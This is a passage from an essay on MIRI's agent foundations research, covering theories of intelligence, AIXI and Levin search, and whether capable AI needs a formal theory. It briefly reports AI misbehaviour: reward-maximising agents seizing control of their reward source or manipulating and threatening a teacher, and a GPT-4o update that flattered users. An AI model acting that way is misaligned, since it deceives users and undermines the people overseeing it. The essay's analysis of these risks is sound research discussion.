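| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly how any AI system will act | The same, for a harder task |

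The case from incidental utility is the easiest to defend, because it doesn't include the claim that this research matters more than other work. The other three cases include the claim that people can't align advanced AI without this research. For deconfusion, supporters compare doing without it to planning a flight to the Moon before the invention of calculus. MIRI's older statement makes a similar comparison with probability theory. People could have built neural networks without probability theory, but they would have had no clear way to state that their examples were independent draws from one source, and so no clear way to notice when this was false.

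Precise specification and prediction differ in how many systems the theory has to cover. Precise specification requires a theory that lets people understand at least one advanced system well enough to predict roughly how it will act, and researchers can design that system to suit the theory. Prediction requires a theory that provides this understanding for every advanced system, including neural networks that nobody designed to be understood.

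If researchers build one system they understand, they still know nothing new about the others. That system makes the world safer only if developers use it instead of the alternatives, and they may not if it is slower or less capable. Prediction would help with whatever systems developers build, but it is much more ambitious. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who had argued for it, although some critics seemed to attribute it to MIRI. One researcher, John Wentworth, did say he was working towards it.

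Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expects that MIRI's theories will never be precise in Rice and Manheim's sense, which requires that people can build on a theory through two or more levels of abstraction. Computers have this kind of precision because chip designers force transistors to behave almost exactly like switches. Errors at one level therefore rarely reach the next, and programmers can ignore the transistors. Layzell's program had no such constraint, and the circuits it found depended on properties of transistors that designers usually ignore. If minds are more like those circuits, a theory of ideal reasoning may be of little use for understanding a real system several levels down.

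According to a colleague's summary, Paul Christiano held the related view that the details of good reasoning might be "messy", which would rule out a neat theory. He was not against theory in general, since he later proposed the heuristic arguments that ARC is developing to estimate how particular neural networks behave.

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI safety at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised a different concern, that even a precise theory might be too demanding to apply to any practical system. As evidence, he noted that AIXI and Solomonoff induction, two theories close to what MIRI wanted, did not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems.

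### Universal AI

Two researchers working on such theories had made bolder claims for them. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, announced a new kind of AI that replaces the "mostly heuristic" methods of earlier decades with general, provably optimal ones. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presented his AIXI model as a mathematical solution to the problem of AI.

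AIXI is an ideal agent that receives observations and rewards from an unknown environment. It considers every program that could be producing them and rules out those that don't fit what it has seen. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

For example, suppose only two programs still fit, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. If an action earns 1 point under the shorter program and 6 under the longer, its expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2. AIXI would prefer it to an action that earns 1.5 under both.

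Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that every agent, however foolish, meets the same standard across all computable environments, because for any behaviour, some environment rewards it. The guarantee therefore does little to distinguish AIXI from other agents. They also showed that an unlucky choice of language for its programs can make AIXI behave very badly, because the language determines which explanations count as short.

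AIXI is also incomputable. A computer can approximate its choices more and more closely, but it can't in general tell when it has reached the right one. Hutter acknowledges that AIXI is more a definition than an algorithm. Any version that runs is therefore an approximation, and AIXI's theorems don't cover it. One such program learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man without being told the rules. These results are good evidence for the approximation, but they are experimental, like the evidence for neural networks.

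Some methods in this tradition can be run and have theorems of their own. One is Levin search, which runs all programs at once, giving each a share of the time equal to its prior probability, until one solves the problem. It is guaranteed to find a solution if one exists and can be checked quickly. But if the program needed is 40 bits long, has a prior probability of 2^(−40), and runs in a thousandth of a second, the search could take about 35 years.

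The search is practical only if someone gives useful programs a higher probability. Schmidhuber reports that his improved version learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 30 disks, which takes over a billion moves. He had given it a suitable set of basic instructions and trained it first on a simpler task that taught it about recursion. Those choices were heuristic, and the theorem guarantees only that the search uses its time well given them.

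Being optimal doesn't make an agent safe, either. AIXI maximises the reward it observes, and Soares and Fallenstein expect agents of this type to seize control of whatever delivers the reward, as in the example of the box. They also object that AIXI's definition separates the agent from its environment, whereas a real computer is part of the world it acts on. Hutter says such an agent might manipulate or threaten a teacher to get more reward, and he leaves open whether it would be benign to humans. He argues that a complete definition at least lets people study such questions mathematically.

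Schmidhuber also guessed that the next upheaval in computing would come by 2015, though he called the guess very naive and speculative. He was confident that the upheaval, if it came, would involve optimal search rather than more limited methods such as feedforward neural networks. The advances since then have come mainly from neural networks, but the theory did have some influence. MIRI notes that DeepMind's founders counted Shane Legg's thesis on universal AI among four signs that the time was right to start work on general AI. Hutter had also argued that predicting text well is closely related to acting intelligently, and developers of language models have since had great success by training networks to predict text.

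### Capable systems without the theory

In 2026 OpenAI's Astra solved mathematical problems that had been open for at least ten years, and nobody had derived Astra from a theory of intelligence. So developers don't need a formal foundation to build a very capable system. Soares and Fallenstein had allowed for this in 2014. They wrote that poorly understood heuristics might be enough to reach superintelligence, but thought it unlikely that people could then align the resulting system.

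MIRI's distinction between a score and a goal also fits what has happened. MIRI had counted language among the problems that people could solve in principle, given enough computing power and a reliable score. Text prediction nearly provides such a score, since developers can check every prediction against the next word. But developers still can't write down the behaviour they want from the finished model. When OpenAI used approval from users as part of a substitute, the resulting update to GPT-4o flattered them.

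OpenAI could decide to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra using tests that had no theory behind them, but passing those tests would not have shown that the model was safe under new conditions. This limitation hardly matters for most uses of AI, because people can measure the failure rate and correct the mistakes. A formal foundation matters most when a single failure would be irreversible, because the acceptable failure rate is then far too low to confirm by testing.

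On the other hand, theorists have not shown since 2014 that they can provide what is needed. Researchers at MIRI made progress on some of its open problems. In 2016, for instance, they published a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. But as far as published documents show, the developers of the most capable models don't rely on this work when they argue that their systems are safe.

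MIRI itself stopped expecting the theory to be ready in time. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed before someone built a dangerous system. Its agent foundations researchers left later that year. In 2025 Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

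This change of strategy is consistent with the original argument. If people can't trust such a system without a theory, and the theory won't be ready before the system is, they shouldn't build it. Someone who rejects that conclusion can argue that mistakes will stay correctable, or that another source of confidence could replace the theory. Guaranteed safe AI is one candidate, but it needs precise definitions of both the world model and harm, so it leaves much of the problem that Soares and Fallenstein described unsolved.
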